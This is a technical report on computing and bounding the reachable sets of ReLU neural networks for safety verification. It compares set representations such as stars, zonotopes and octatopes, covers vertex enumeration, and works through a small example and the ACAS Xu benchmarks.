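# Bounding the Reachable Sets of Neural Networks with Computational Geometry

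## What the reachable set of a network is, and what it means to bound it

The reachable set of a neural network is the set of all outputs that the network can produce when its input ranges over a given set. It covers infinitely many inputs at once, which an engineer needs to guarantee that a flight controller never issues a dangerous command, or that no small disturbance of a photograph changes the label a classifier gives it. For networks with ReLU activations, a large and common family, the reachable set is made of flat-faced pieces and a computer can work it out exactly, but the number of pieces can double with every neuron. Most practical methods therefore bound the set by computing a simpler shape that contains it, and much of the research goes into keeping that shape tight without too much computation.

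### ReLU networks and their sets

A feed-forward network passes a vector through a series of layers. Each hidden layer first applies an affine map, z = Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. An affine map can stretch, rotate, shear, flatten and shift a shape, but it keeps straight lines straight. The layer then applies an activation function to each coordinate of z separately. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron is one coordinate together with its activation. The output layer usually stops after the affine map. Without the ReLUs, the network would collapse into a single affine map.

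If a network computes the function f, its reachable set for an input set X is f(X), the set of all outputs f(x) with x in X. Usually X is a polytope, a bounded convex set with flat faces, such as a square or a cube. (A set is convex when it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.) In *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Tran, Musau and colleagues describe X by a system of linear inequalities, but a list of its corner points would also define it.

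An affine map always turns a polytope into a polytope, but a ReLU layer can turn one into a set that isn't convex. For example, applying ReLU to both coordinates of the segment from (-1, 1) to (1, -1) produces an L with its corner at the origin. The half with a negative first coordinate lands on the vertical axis, and the other half lands on the horizontal axis. The convex hull of the L, the smallest convex set that contains it, is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and nearly all of that triangle lies outside the layer's actual outputs. Convex hulls will come up often because convex sets are easy to compute with and reachable sets are seldom convex.

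Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved that if the input set of a ReLU network is a finite union of polyhedra (flat-faced convex sets, bounded or not), then so is the output set of every layer. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns of signs before the ReLU is applied. On the part of the set where one pattern holds, the ReLU keeps some coordinates and sets the rest to zero. This is an affine map, so it sends polyhedra to polyhedra, and the layer's output set is the union of the images for all the patterns.

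Many of the 2ⁿ parts are usually empty, because many neurons never change sign. A neuron whose z stays at or above 0 over the whole set outputs z unchanged, and one whose z stays at or below 0 outputs a constant 0. Both are linear over the set, so the extra computation comes from the unstable neurons, whose z can be negative or positive there.

### A network small enough to do by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases, and it will serve as the test case for every method in later sections:

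z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y₁ = a₁ + a₂ and y₂ = a₁ − a₂

Both inputs range over [-1, 1], so X is a square. The first affine map sends the square's corners to (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2), so the set of all z is the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. Both z₁ and z₂ range from -2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable.

The ReLUs leave the quarter of the diamond where both coordinates are positive unchanged. This quarter is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The quarter with z₁ positive and z₂ negative flattens onto the edge from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and the quarter with z₁ negative and z₂ positive flattens onto the edge from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The quarter where both are negative collapses to the origin. Both edges and the origin are already part of the triangle, so the set of all a is the triangle itself. We were lucky to get such a simple shape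 in this example, and the L above is more typical.

The last affine map sends the three corners to (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, -2), so the reachable set is the triangle with these corners. Its first coordinate runs from 0 to 2.

The property to prove throughout is y₁ ≤ 2.5, which is true because the maximum of y₁ is 2. A method proves it if its upper bound on y₁ is at most 2.5, and the gap between that bound and 2 measures how loose the bound is.

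### Safety as a question of whether two sets meet

A safety property specifies a set U of outputs that must never occur, called the unsafe set. Xiang and colleagues define a network as safe on X if and only if f(X) and U have no point in common. In the example, U is the half-plane y₁ > 2.5, and y₁ is at most 2 in the triangle, so the two are disjoint.

Most tools treat the same condition as a search for a counterexample, which is an input x in X whose output breaks the property. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) poses it this way. The network is safe exactly when no counterexample exists. Somewhat confusingly, a verifier therefore returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) when it has proved the property and "sat" when it has found a violation.

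Realistic properties also fit this form, and researchers usually test them on ACAS Xu. This is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but in this field the name also refers to 45 small prototype networks for that system. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested its verifier on these networks, which were meant to replace a lookup table of over 2 GB with less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers describing the position, heading and speed of two aircraft, passes them through six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and returns a score for each of five advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

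Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) states this as y₁ ≤ 1500, which has the same form as y₁ ≤ 2.5. The third property forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. Its unsafe set contains the outputs whose first score is the lowest, which are those that satisfy the four inequalities y₁ ≤ y₂ through y₁ ≤ y₅.

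Tools have improved a great deal on this benchmark. In 2017 Katz and colleagues spent 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days, proving the first property on 41 of the networks, and ran out of time on the other four. The benchmark now has 186 queries. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all of them, 139 proved and 47 violated, under a limit of 116 seconds per query. ACAS Xu no longer separates the best tools, but it is still useful for comparing methods because almost every method in this report has results on it.

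Robustness can be checked the same way. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. The input set is therefore a small cube around x. The unsafe set is a union with one part for each rival label, containing the outputs where that label ranks at least as high as the right one, and each part is tested separately. By repeating the test for several values of δ, they found that the largest safe δ for one ACAS Xu input lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

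If the output set is a polytope and U is a half-space, a computer can check that they are disjoint by solving one linear program. A linear program is the problem of maximising a linear function over the points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and efficient solvers for it have existed for decades. In the example, the solver maximises y₁ over the triangle and gets 2, which is below 2.5, so the sets are disjoint. If the output set is a union of polytopes, the computer solves one linear program per polytope.

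One can also pass the entire network to a solver instead of constructing the set. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, give each neuron a switch t that must be 0 or 1, choose a large constant M, and write a = ReLU(z) as four inequalities: a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ z + Mt and a ≤ M(1 − t). When t = 0, the inequalities force a = z, which is possible only if z is not negative. When t = 1, they force a = 0, which is possible only if z is not positive. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti show that it has a solution exactly when some input in X leads to an output in U. The solver still has to search through the sign patterns, which the switches now encode.

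### Enclosures and what they can prove

An over-approximation, or enclosure, of f(X) is a set R that contains f(X) and possibly other points. If R does not intersect the unsafe set, then neither does f(X), so we can prove that the property holds without computing f(X).

The enclosure that takes the least computation is a box, which interval arithmetic finds by computing a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. The lower bound uses the reverse. ReLU sends the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

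On the example, it gives z₁ and z₂ in [-2, 2], then a₁ and a₂ in [0, 2], then y₁ in [0, 4] and y₂ in [-2, 2]. The range for y₂ happens to be exact. The range for y₁ is twice as long as the exact range, and since 4 is more than 2.5, the proof fails.

The excess arises because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. For y₁ to reach 4, both hidden neurons would have to output 2 at once. That requires x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2, so x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, a point outside the square. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a simpler example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives the bound [−1, 1].

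The error in box bounds builds up quickly from layer to layer, as Tran and colleagues remark. In their example, a network with three hidden neurons, the first output actually lies in [0, 0.5], but the box bound is [0, 2.5]. They reduce the error by splitting the input set into smaller pieces and bounding each one separately. On the running example, splitting the input set into four strips of width 0.5 along x₂ lowers the bound on y₁ to exactly 2.5, which is just enough. Verifiers organise this splitting into a search called branch and bound. Splitting is easy with two inputs, but a grid over hundreds of inputs is infeasible, so much effort has gone into finding better shapes than boxes.

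If an enclosure fails to prove a property, the property may be either true or false. For example, y₁ ≤ 2.5 is true, while y₁ ≤ 1.5 is false because the input (1, 0) gives y₁ = 2. The interval [0, 4] extends past both bounds, so the test gives the same result for both properties. Some of the points where R meets U may be points that no input produces. Proving a violation therefore requires an actual input, which one run of the network can confirm. The competition that Ladner and colleagues organise follows this rule. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run that input through the network themselves.

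An under-approximation, or inner bound, contains only outputs that the network can reach. Unlike an over-approximation, it can disprove a property, by intersecting U, but it leaves the question open if it misses U. The simplest inner bound is a set of sampled outputs. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and declares the property proved if those extremes stay clear of the unsafe set. It got 157 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries right and incurred no penalties on them. Its developer still describes its positive verdicts as unsound, rightly, because the search may have missed an input that violates the property.

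A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every query, given enough time. Exact computation of the reachable set is both, whereas an enclosure used alone is sound but incomplete. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) classifies them the same way. The competition penalizes unsoundness much more than incompleteness, giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Theoretical soundness also assumes exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers, corrected for accumulated rounding, and acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

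### Where the approach came from

Three papers from 2017 set out the main approaches to verifying neural networks. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs and used it to search for counterexamples. Lomuscio and Maganti encoded the problem as a mixed-integer program. Xiang, Tran and Johnson instead treated verification as geometry, computing the output set itself, layer by layer, as a union of polyhedra.

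The central question comes from control engineering, where people had long asked which states a moving system can reach from a given set of starting states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to show that a system avoids an unsafe set. The first is to compute forward from the starting states and check that none of the states reached are in the unsafe set. The second is to compute backward from the unsafe set to find the states that lead into it, and check that the current state is not one of them. For a network, layers take the place of time steps, and the forward method works almost the same way.

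Some of the tools also came from control research. Xiang and colleagues ran their polyhedron operations in the Multi-Parametric Toolbox, a MATLAB package from the control community. Albarghouthi traces the zonotope, a polytope built by adding up line segments, to a 2005 paper by Girard on hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches. The first work to propagate a zonotope through a neural network came in 2018.

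## Choosing a representation for the set

A computer stores a polytope as a finite list of numbers, and quite different lists can describe the same polytope. Each kind makes some steps through a network fast and others slow, so the choice largely determines which networks a method can handle.

### The formulas

A box has a centre c and a half-width dᵢ for each coordinate. It contains the points whose i-th coordinate is cᵢ + dᵢαᵢ for some αᵢ between -1 and 1. Describing a box in n dimensions takes 2n numbers.

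The half-space form of a polytope is {x : Ax ≤ b}, where each row of A, with its entry of b, is one linear inequality. The vertex form is a list of points whose convex hull is the polytope. By the Minkowski-Weyl theorem, every polytope has both forms. The diamond in the running example has four inequalities, ±z₁ ± z₂ ≤ 2, and four vertices. In n dimensions, storing m inequalities takes m(n + 1) numbers, and storing r vertices takes rn (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*).

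A zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ is the set of points c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, where every coefficient αᵢ ranges over [-1, 1]. The diamond is a zonotope with centre 0 and generators (1, 1) and (1, -1), and its coefficients are the inputs x₁ and x₂. Reversing the signs of all the coefficients reflects a point through the centre, so every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The triangle of hidden values a, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), isn't symmetric about any point, so it isn't a zonotope.

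A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy, so it can describe any polytope. The triangle has centre (1, 1), generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the equation α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = -1. The third generator doesn't move the point, but α₃ can't go below -1. The equation therefore requires α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, which means a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.

A star set uses inequalities instead. It is the set of points c + Vα with Cα ≤ d, where the columns of V are the basis vectors. The general definition allows any condition on α, but *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* uses only linear inequalities, and so will we. Consider the part of the diamond where both hidden neurons are active. As a star, it has the same centre and vectors as the diamond, the four bounds -1 ≤ α₁, α₂ ≤ 1, and two new inequalities, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0. Since α₁ and α₂ are still the original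 inputs, these inequalities describe exactly which inputs lead to this part. If a piece of the output set is unsafe, its star therefore gives all the inputs that produce it.

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, proposed two shapes that are more general than zonotopes but are still stars with restricted inequalities. A hexatope allows only bounds on single coefficients and inequalities of the form αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b. An octatope also allows sums, so its inequalities have the form ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ b.

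The active part of the diamond is a triangle of area 2, while the whole diamond has area 8. A zonotope with the same generator directions can only narrow the range of each coefficient separately, to [0, 1] for α₁ and [-1, 1] for α₂, which leaves a rectangle of area 4. A hexatope can also use α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0, which reduces the area to 3. An octatope can use both this inequality and α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, so it represents the triangle exactly. This exactness depends on the weights all being 1 or -1. A neuron that computes x₁ + 3x₂ would need the inequality α₁ + 3α₂ ≥ 0, and an octatope with these coefficients could only enclose the resulting set.

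The ranking holds for a fixed set of coefficients. With enough coefficients, every polytope is a hexatope. This is because the inequalities 0 ≤ α₁ ≤ α₂ ≤ … ≤ αₖ ≤ 1 describe a simplex (the k-dimensional version of a triangle), and any polytope with k + 1 corners is an affine image of that simplex. But this construction needs almost as many coefficients as corners, which is usually far too many.

All these shapes are convex. Hybrid and polynomial zonotopes extend the same formula to non-convex sets.

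### What each operation costs

A layer first applies an affine map to the set. Exact methods then cut the set with half-spaces such as z₁ ≥ 0 and check whether each piece is empty. To limit the number of pieces, some methods replace several of them with the convex hull of their union. Testing for unstable neurons and testing the property both require maximizing a linear function ℓ·x over the set. This maximum, as a function of the direction ℓ, is the support function of the set.

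In the table, W is an n × n matrix, m is the number of inequalities, r is the number of listed points, p is the number of generators or coefficients, and LP stands for linear program. "Enclosure" means that the exact result generally can't be expressed in the representation with the same coefficients, so a method must use a larger set.

| Representation | Affine map | Cut with a half-space | Hull of a union | Emptiness | Maximum |
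|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | enclosure, O(n²) | enclosure, O(n) | enclosure, O(n) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Half-space form | O(n³ + mn²) if W is invertible, otherwise can be exponential | add one row | can be exponential | one LP | one LP |
| Vertex form | O(rn²) | O(r²n), and the list can grow with every cut | join the lists | read off | O(rn) |
| Zonotope | O(pn²) | enclosure | enclosure | never empty | O(pn) |
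| Hexatope, octatope | O(pn²) | enclosure, O(p²) LPs | enclosure | O(pm) | one minimum-cost flow |
| Constrained zonotope | O(pn²) | add one coefficient and one equation | exact, a few times larger | one LP | one LP |
| Star set | O(pn²) | add one inequality | exact, sizes add up | one LP | one LP |

The affine map takes little computation for zonotopes and the representations built on them, because it only multiplies the centre and the vectors by W and shifts the centre, without changing the conditions on the coefficients α. Cutting a star with the half-space ℓ·x ≤ g keeps the centre and vectors and adds the condition (ℓ·V)α ≤ g − ℓ·c.

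In half-space form, an invertible W is easy to handle, because one can substitute x = W⁻¹(z − b) into each inequality. An inactive ReLU's map is never invertible, since it sends a whole range of values to 0, so the computer has to eliminate a variable instead. The classical procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, pairs every lower bound on the variable with every upper bound. For example, the inequalities z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2 describe the quarter of the diamond where only the first neuron is active. To flatten it onto the horizontal axis, we pair z₁ − 2 ≤ z₂ with z₂ ≤ 0 and get z₁ ≤ 2. In general, k lower bounds and k upper bounds give k² inequalities, and the next elimination starts from that longer list.

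Even without redundant inequalities, the result can be huge. A cube in 50 dimensions has 100 inequalities, 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) vertices and 50 generators. Suppose it is mapped to 5 dimensions, as the last layer of an ACAS Xu network maps 50 neurons to 5 scores. The image is a zonotope that still has 50 generators, and storing them with the centre takes only 255 numbers. If no special alignments occur, each choice of 4 generators gives two parallel faces, so the image has 2 × C(50, 4) = 460,600 inequalities, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It has 2 × [C(49, 0) + C(49, 1) + C(49, 2) + C(49, 3) + C(49, 4)] = 463,052 vertices. The map to fewer dimensions therefore removes nearly all of the vertices but multiplies the number of inequalities by 4,606.

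The convex hull of a union can also need a very large number of inequalities in half-space form. In 50 dimensions, the hull of the 50 segments from -1 to 1 along the coordinate axes has only 100 corners but 2⁵⁰ facets, each needing its own inequality.

Stars avoid the elimination by keeping the extra variables. A point in the hull of two stars is a weighted average of a point in each, with weights λ and 1 − λ. If β₁ and β₂ are the two stars' coefficients multiplied by these weights, the hull is a star with p₁ + p₂ + 1 coefficients and the conditions C₁β₁ ≤ λd₁, C₂β₂ ≤ (1 − λ)d₂ and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1. The added variables and conditions make every later linear program over the new star larger.

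A polytope in vertex form is hard to cut with a half-space. New corners appear where the polytope's edges cross the cutting plane, but a list of points doesn't record the edges. One can join every point inside the half-space to every point outside it and keep all the crossings, up to r²/4 of them for a list of r points. Most of these crossings aren't corners, and if they stay in the list, the next cut may roughly square the list's length again.

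The maximum over a zonotope is ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + … + |ℓ·gₚ|, because the sign of each coefficient can be chosen independently. For z₁ on the diamond, this gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Over a star, the coefficients constrain one another, so a solver has to find the best combination by linear programming. In one ACAS Xu test by Bak and colleagues, a commercial solver took only 0.17 milliseconds per linear program on average, but exact methods solve a great many of them.

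Hexatopes and octatopes were meant to reduce this computation. Finding their maximum reduces to a minimum-cost flow problem, which asks how to send goods through a network at the lowest total cost. That problem has strongly polynomial algorithms, whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints, not on how many digits the numbers have. When Bak and colleagues wrote, nobody knew of such an algorithm for general linear programs. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released one in November 2026, so this theoretical distinction has gone. Any remaining advantage has to come from faster software, but in the test above the flow solver was about 11 times slower than the commercial one and failed on 0.65% of the calls.

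### Converting between inequalities and vertices

The half-space form is good for cutting sets, and the vertex form is good for mapping them and taking hulls. A method can convert between the two, but the conversion is often the bottleneck. Xiang and colleagues' early method worked with polyhedra. The star method of Tran and colleagues ran more than 70 times faster than a polyhedron-based method on ACAS Xu, which they attribute to avoiding slow affine maps.

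The double description method, which Motzkin and colleagues published in 1953, converts inequalities to vertices by adding one inequality at a time and updating the list of vertices. Each step has three parts:

1. Evaluate the new inequality at every vertex.
2. Discard the vertices that violate it.
3. Add a vertex wherever the new boundary crosses an edge between a kept vertex and a discarded one.

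In the running example, the box bound on the hidden values is the square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2). We add the inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.5, which is the property we want to prove. Its left side equals 0, 2, 4 and 2 at the corners, so only (2, 2) violates the inequality and is removed. The new boundary crosses the two edges that met there at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), which makes the set a pentagon.

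The next constraint is a₁ − a₂ ≤ 1. The left side is 2 at (2, 0) and 1.5 at (2, 0.5), so the constraint removes both corners and the edge between them. The line a₁ − a₂ = 1 crosses the edge from (0, 0) to (2, 0) at (1, 0), and the edge from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) at (1.75, 0.75). The final corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1.75, 0.75), (0.5, 2) and (0, 2).

In a polygon, it's obvious which corners share an edge. In n dimensions, two vertices share an edge when the inequalities that hold with equality at both include n − 1 linearly independent ones. Checking this for all the relevant pairs takes much of the method's running time. The method suits problems where inequalities arrive gradually. *G-ORACLE* (2026), a method for exploring designs of energy systems, uses it to update a vertex list after each new half-space instead of recomputing the list from scratch.

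Its main weakness is that the intermediate polytopes can have far more vertices than the final one, as Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub explain in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (2026). Suppose the inequalities are 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for 50 variables, followed by x₁ + … + x₅₀ ≤ 1. The method first builds a cube with 2⁵⁰ vertices, and then the last inequality discards all but 51. If the method had started with that inequality and the lower bounds, it would never have stored more than 51. No general rule always finds a good order for the inequalities. Tools that bound several neurons jointly use a variant, the partial double description method, which gives up some exactness for speed.

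The same algorithm can also convert vertices to inequalities. If the origin lies inside a polytope, each vertex v defines an inequality v·y ≤ 1. Together, these inequalities define a second polytope, the dual, whose vertices correspond to the faces of the first.

Reverse search (Avis and Fukuda, 1992) doesn't build intermediate polytopes. It relies on the simplex method, which solves a linear program by moving along edges from vertex to vertex until it reaches an optimal one. With a fixed rule for choosing the next step, there is exactly one path from each vertex to the optimum, and these paths form a tree. Reverse search starts at the optimum and explores the tree backwards, moving from each vertex to the neighbours from which the simplex method would step to it. It doesn't need to store the vertices it has visited, and different computers can explore different branches.

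Reverse search is efficient for simple polytopes, which in n dimensions have exactly n faces meeting at every vertex. A cube is simple, but a square pyramid isn't, because four faces meet at its tip. For a simple polytope with v vertices and f faces, *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) gives a running time of O(vfn). When more than n faces meet at a vertex, that vertex has several algebraic descriptions in the simplex method, called bases, and reverse search may have to visit all of them.

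### How many vertices, and how hard they are to find

The upper bound theorem, which Peter McMullen proved in 1970, gives the largest possible number of vertices for a polytope with m inequalities in n dimensions. Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, it is

C(m − ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋, m − n) + C(m − ⌊(n + 2)/2⌋, m − n).

For a polygon this limit is m, since a polygon with m sides has m vertices. With 50 inequalities, the limit is 2,162 vertices in 5 dimensions and 1,357,510 in 10. With 100 inequalities in 50 dimensions, it is about 7 × 10¹⁹, far more than the cube's 1.1 × 10¹⁵ vertices. For a fixed dimension n, the limit grows like m to the power ⌊n/2⌋.

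Any algorithm that lists exponentially many vertices needs exponential time just to write them down, so it is fairer to measure its running time against the combined size of the input and output. For unbounded polyhedra, no algorithm can list all the vertices in time polynomial in this combined size unless P = NP. *Forbidden vertices* (2013) summarises the known results. Given the inequalities that define such a polyhedron and some of its vertices, it is NP-hard to decide whether another vertex exists, even if every vertex coordinate is 0 or 1.

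For polytopes, which are bounded, the question still appears to be open. Kaibel and Pfetsch (2003) listed it as open in *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*, but noted efficient algorithms for simple polytopes and for simplicial ones, whose faces are all simplices. In October 2026, Allamigeon and colleagues described a closely related problem as open: whether every complete list of vertices has a proof of completeness that a computer can check in polynomial time. A fast enumeration algorithm would have settled that too, because a computer could run it and compare the lists.

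The results of November 2026 are related to this question but don't answer it. Besides giving the linear programming algorithm, OpenAI's papers disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a path with polynomially many edges connects any two vertices of a polytope. Kalai describes counterexamples that are simple polytopes with 2n faces in n dimensions. If the simplex method starts at the wrong vertex of one of these, it can need more than polynomially many steps, whatever pivot rule it uses. But reverse search still lists the vertices of any simple polytope in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. The unsolved cases of enumeration are polytopes where more than n faces meet at some vertex.

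*On the Vertices of Delta-modular Polyhedra* (2025) shows how those crowded vertices affect the bound on the time needed to list all the vertices. The normal cone of a vertex is the set of directions in which that vertex is a maximum. Together the normal cones fill the space, and one can divide them further into simple cones with n edges each. If τ bounds the number of simple cones in such a division, listing the vertices takes O(nm²τ) operations. τ can equal the number of vertices when the polytope is simple, but otherwise it may be much larger, and then the bound is no longer polynomial in the size of the output.

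Normal cones can also be used to check a finished list of vertices, which is complete exactly when the normal cones of its points cover every direction. If we left the corner (2, -2) off the list for the reachable triangle in the running example, the direction (0, -1) would be uncovered, because y₂ is smallest only at that corner. Allamigeon and colleagues built a checker on this idea and proved it correct in the proof assistant Rocq, except for two underlying theorems proved on paper. The checker typically took a fifth to two thirds of the time that the standard reverse-search program needed to find the vertices, though it relies on a certificate made from that program's output. So a verifier that can compute vertex lists can have them checked in modest extra time.

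### What to use when

The number of inputs rules out some representations. An ACAS Xu input box has 5 dimensions, 10 inequalities and 32 vertices, so any of the forms can represent it. Vertices are practical at this size, especially if the program also stores the edges, because it then only has to examine the edges that cross a cut. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If each pixel can vary independently, the input box has 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, which is too many to store. A zonotope needs 784 generators to represent the same box, and a star needs 784 coefficients and 1,568 inequalities.

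Stars are the natural choice if the proof needs the exact reachable set and the network has few unstable neurons. They can represent every polytope, and mapping or cutting them takes little computation. However, the number of stars can double at each unstable neuron, and each cut adds an inequality, so the linear programs slowly grow. With hundreds of unstable neurons, it makes sense to try a single enclosure first. Zonotopes are fast for this, but cutting a zonotope generally doesn't produce another zonotope, and checking whether one zonotope contains another is hard in the worst case. If there is time to solve the linear programs, a star can also serve as the enclosure and is usually tighter.

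An analysis can use more than one representation. Bak and colleagues computed exact sets with stars, but kept a simpler enclosure alongside each star. If the enclosure showed that a neuron couldn't change sign, they skipped the linear program. For the third property on one ACAS Xu network, stars alone needed 91,762 linear programs to find the neurons' ranges. Adding zonotopes that ignored the cuts reduced this to 11,152. Tightening the enclosures after each cut reduced it to 3,382 with zonotopes and 2,571 with octatopes. Any filter of this kind would still need at least 1,886, because in those cases the neuron really could take either sign.

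However, the tightening itself needs 12,765 linear programs for the zonotopes and 115,200 for the octatopes. Adding both counts gives 16,147 and 117,771, so the octatopes needed more linear programs than the stars alone. The same was true on all seven queries in the experiment, and the plain zonotope had the lowest total on each. Until someone finds a way to tighten octatopes with fewer linear programs, the best-supported choice for exact work on networks of this size is a star with an untightened zonotope beside it.

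## Computing the exact set by splitting at each ReLU

Xiang and colleagues computed a layer's output set by going through its sign patterns. But a layer with 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ sign patterns, and most can't occur if the network has few inputs. For example, 50 hyperplanes divide a 5-dimensional set into at most 2,369,936 parts. Later methods split the set on one neuron at a time, and if a part is empty, they skip all the patterns that would subdivide it.

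### The star algorithm

Tran and colleagues store the input set as a star, with centre c, basis vectors V and linear inequalities on the coefficients α. Each layer then takes five steps:

1. Apply the affine map, by replacing c with Wc + b and V with WV.
2. Find the range of each neuron's input zᵢ over the star, by minimising and maximising it with linear programs.
3. If zᵢ is never negative, leave the star as it is. If zᵢ is never positive, set the i-th entry of c and the i-th row of V to zero.
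4. If the neuron is unstable, make two copies of the star. Add the inequality zᵢ ≥ 0 to the first copy. Add zᵢ ≤ 0 to the second, and set its i-th entry and row to zero.
5. Go on to the next neuron with every star produced so far.

After the last neuron, each star enters the next layer separately, so different processor cores can work on different stars.

In the running example, the coefficients are the inputs x₁ and x₂ themselves. The first neuron's input, x₁ + x₂, ranges from -2 to 2, so the algorithm splits the star along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. In both halves, x₁ − x₂ still ranges from -2 to 2, so each half splits again. The last affine map then gives four stars:

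| Signs of z₁, z₂ | Corners of the input region | Output on that region | Set of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, -1) | (2x₁, 2x₂) | triangle (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, -2) |
| +, − | (0, 0), (1, 1), (-1, 1) | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2) |
| −, + | (0, 0), (1, -1), (-1, -1) | (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, -2) |
| −, − | (0, 0), (-1, 1), (-1, -1) | (0, 0) | the point (0, 0) |

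Solving one linear program per star gives maximum values for y₁ of 2, 2, 2 and 0. All four are below 2.5, which proves the property. The largest, 2, is the exact maximum of y₁.

The two segments and the point lie inside the triangle, so they add nothing to the output set. The older polyhedron method of Tran and colleagues splits the same way, but after each split it deletes the flattened half if it lies inside the other half. On this example, it would leave only the triangle. The star method keeps all four pieces. This is wasteful if we only want the output set, but each piece comes from different inputs, which will be useful below.

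### The worst case

Each unstable neuron can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can produce 2ᴺ of them. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The difficulty is almost entirely in the number of stars, because each star stays small. A split adds one inequality and no coefficients, so a star that starts with p inequalities on m coefficients ends with at most N + p inequalities on the same m coefficients. Checking it against an unsafe set with s inequalities takes one linear program with at most N + p + s inequalities. For the third ACAS Xu property, that is at most 314 inequalities in 5 unknowns.

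In practice, the number of stars is far below the worst case. Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars for one input set on one ACAS Xu network. But the number depends heavily on how much of the input space the property covers, and other queries on these networks produce hundreds of thousands of stars or more.

### Finding every input that violates a property

A star's coefficients describe the same input at every layer, so we can also use the final stars to find the unsafe inputs. We add the unsafe set's inequalities to each final star, discard the stars that become empty, and restore the original centre and basis vectors of the rest. Tran and colleagues prove that the union of the resulting sets is exactly the set of inputs in X that violate the property.

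The property y₁ ≤ 1.5 is false. In the first star y₁ = 2x₁, so the unsafe inputs are those with x₁ > 0.75, which form a trapezoid with corners (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (1, -1) and (0.75, -0.75). The second star adds the triangle with corners (0.75, 0.75), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), the third adds its mirror image below, and the fourth contains no unsafe inputs. The three pieces cover 14% of the input square. Their union isn't convex, so no single polytope could describe it exactly.

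Tran and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network on a property they had written to fail. Of the 421 stars, 60 reached the unsafe set, and constructing the complete set of violating inputs from them took 0.99 seconds. Finding a single violation is often much easier, since random sampling may be enough, but the complete set shows how large the faulty regions are and where they lie.

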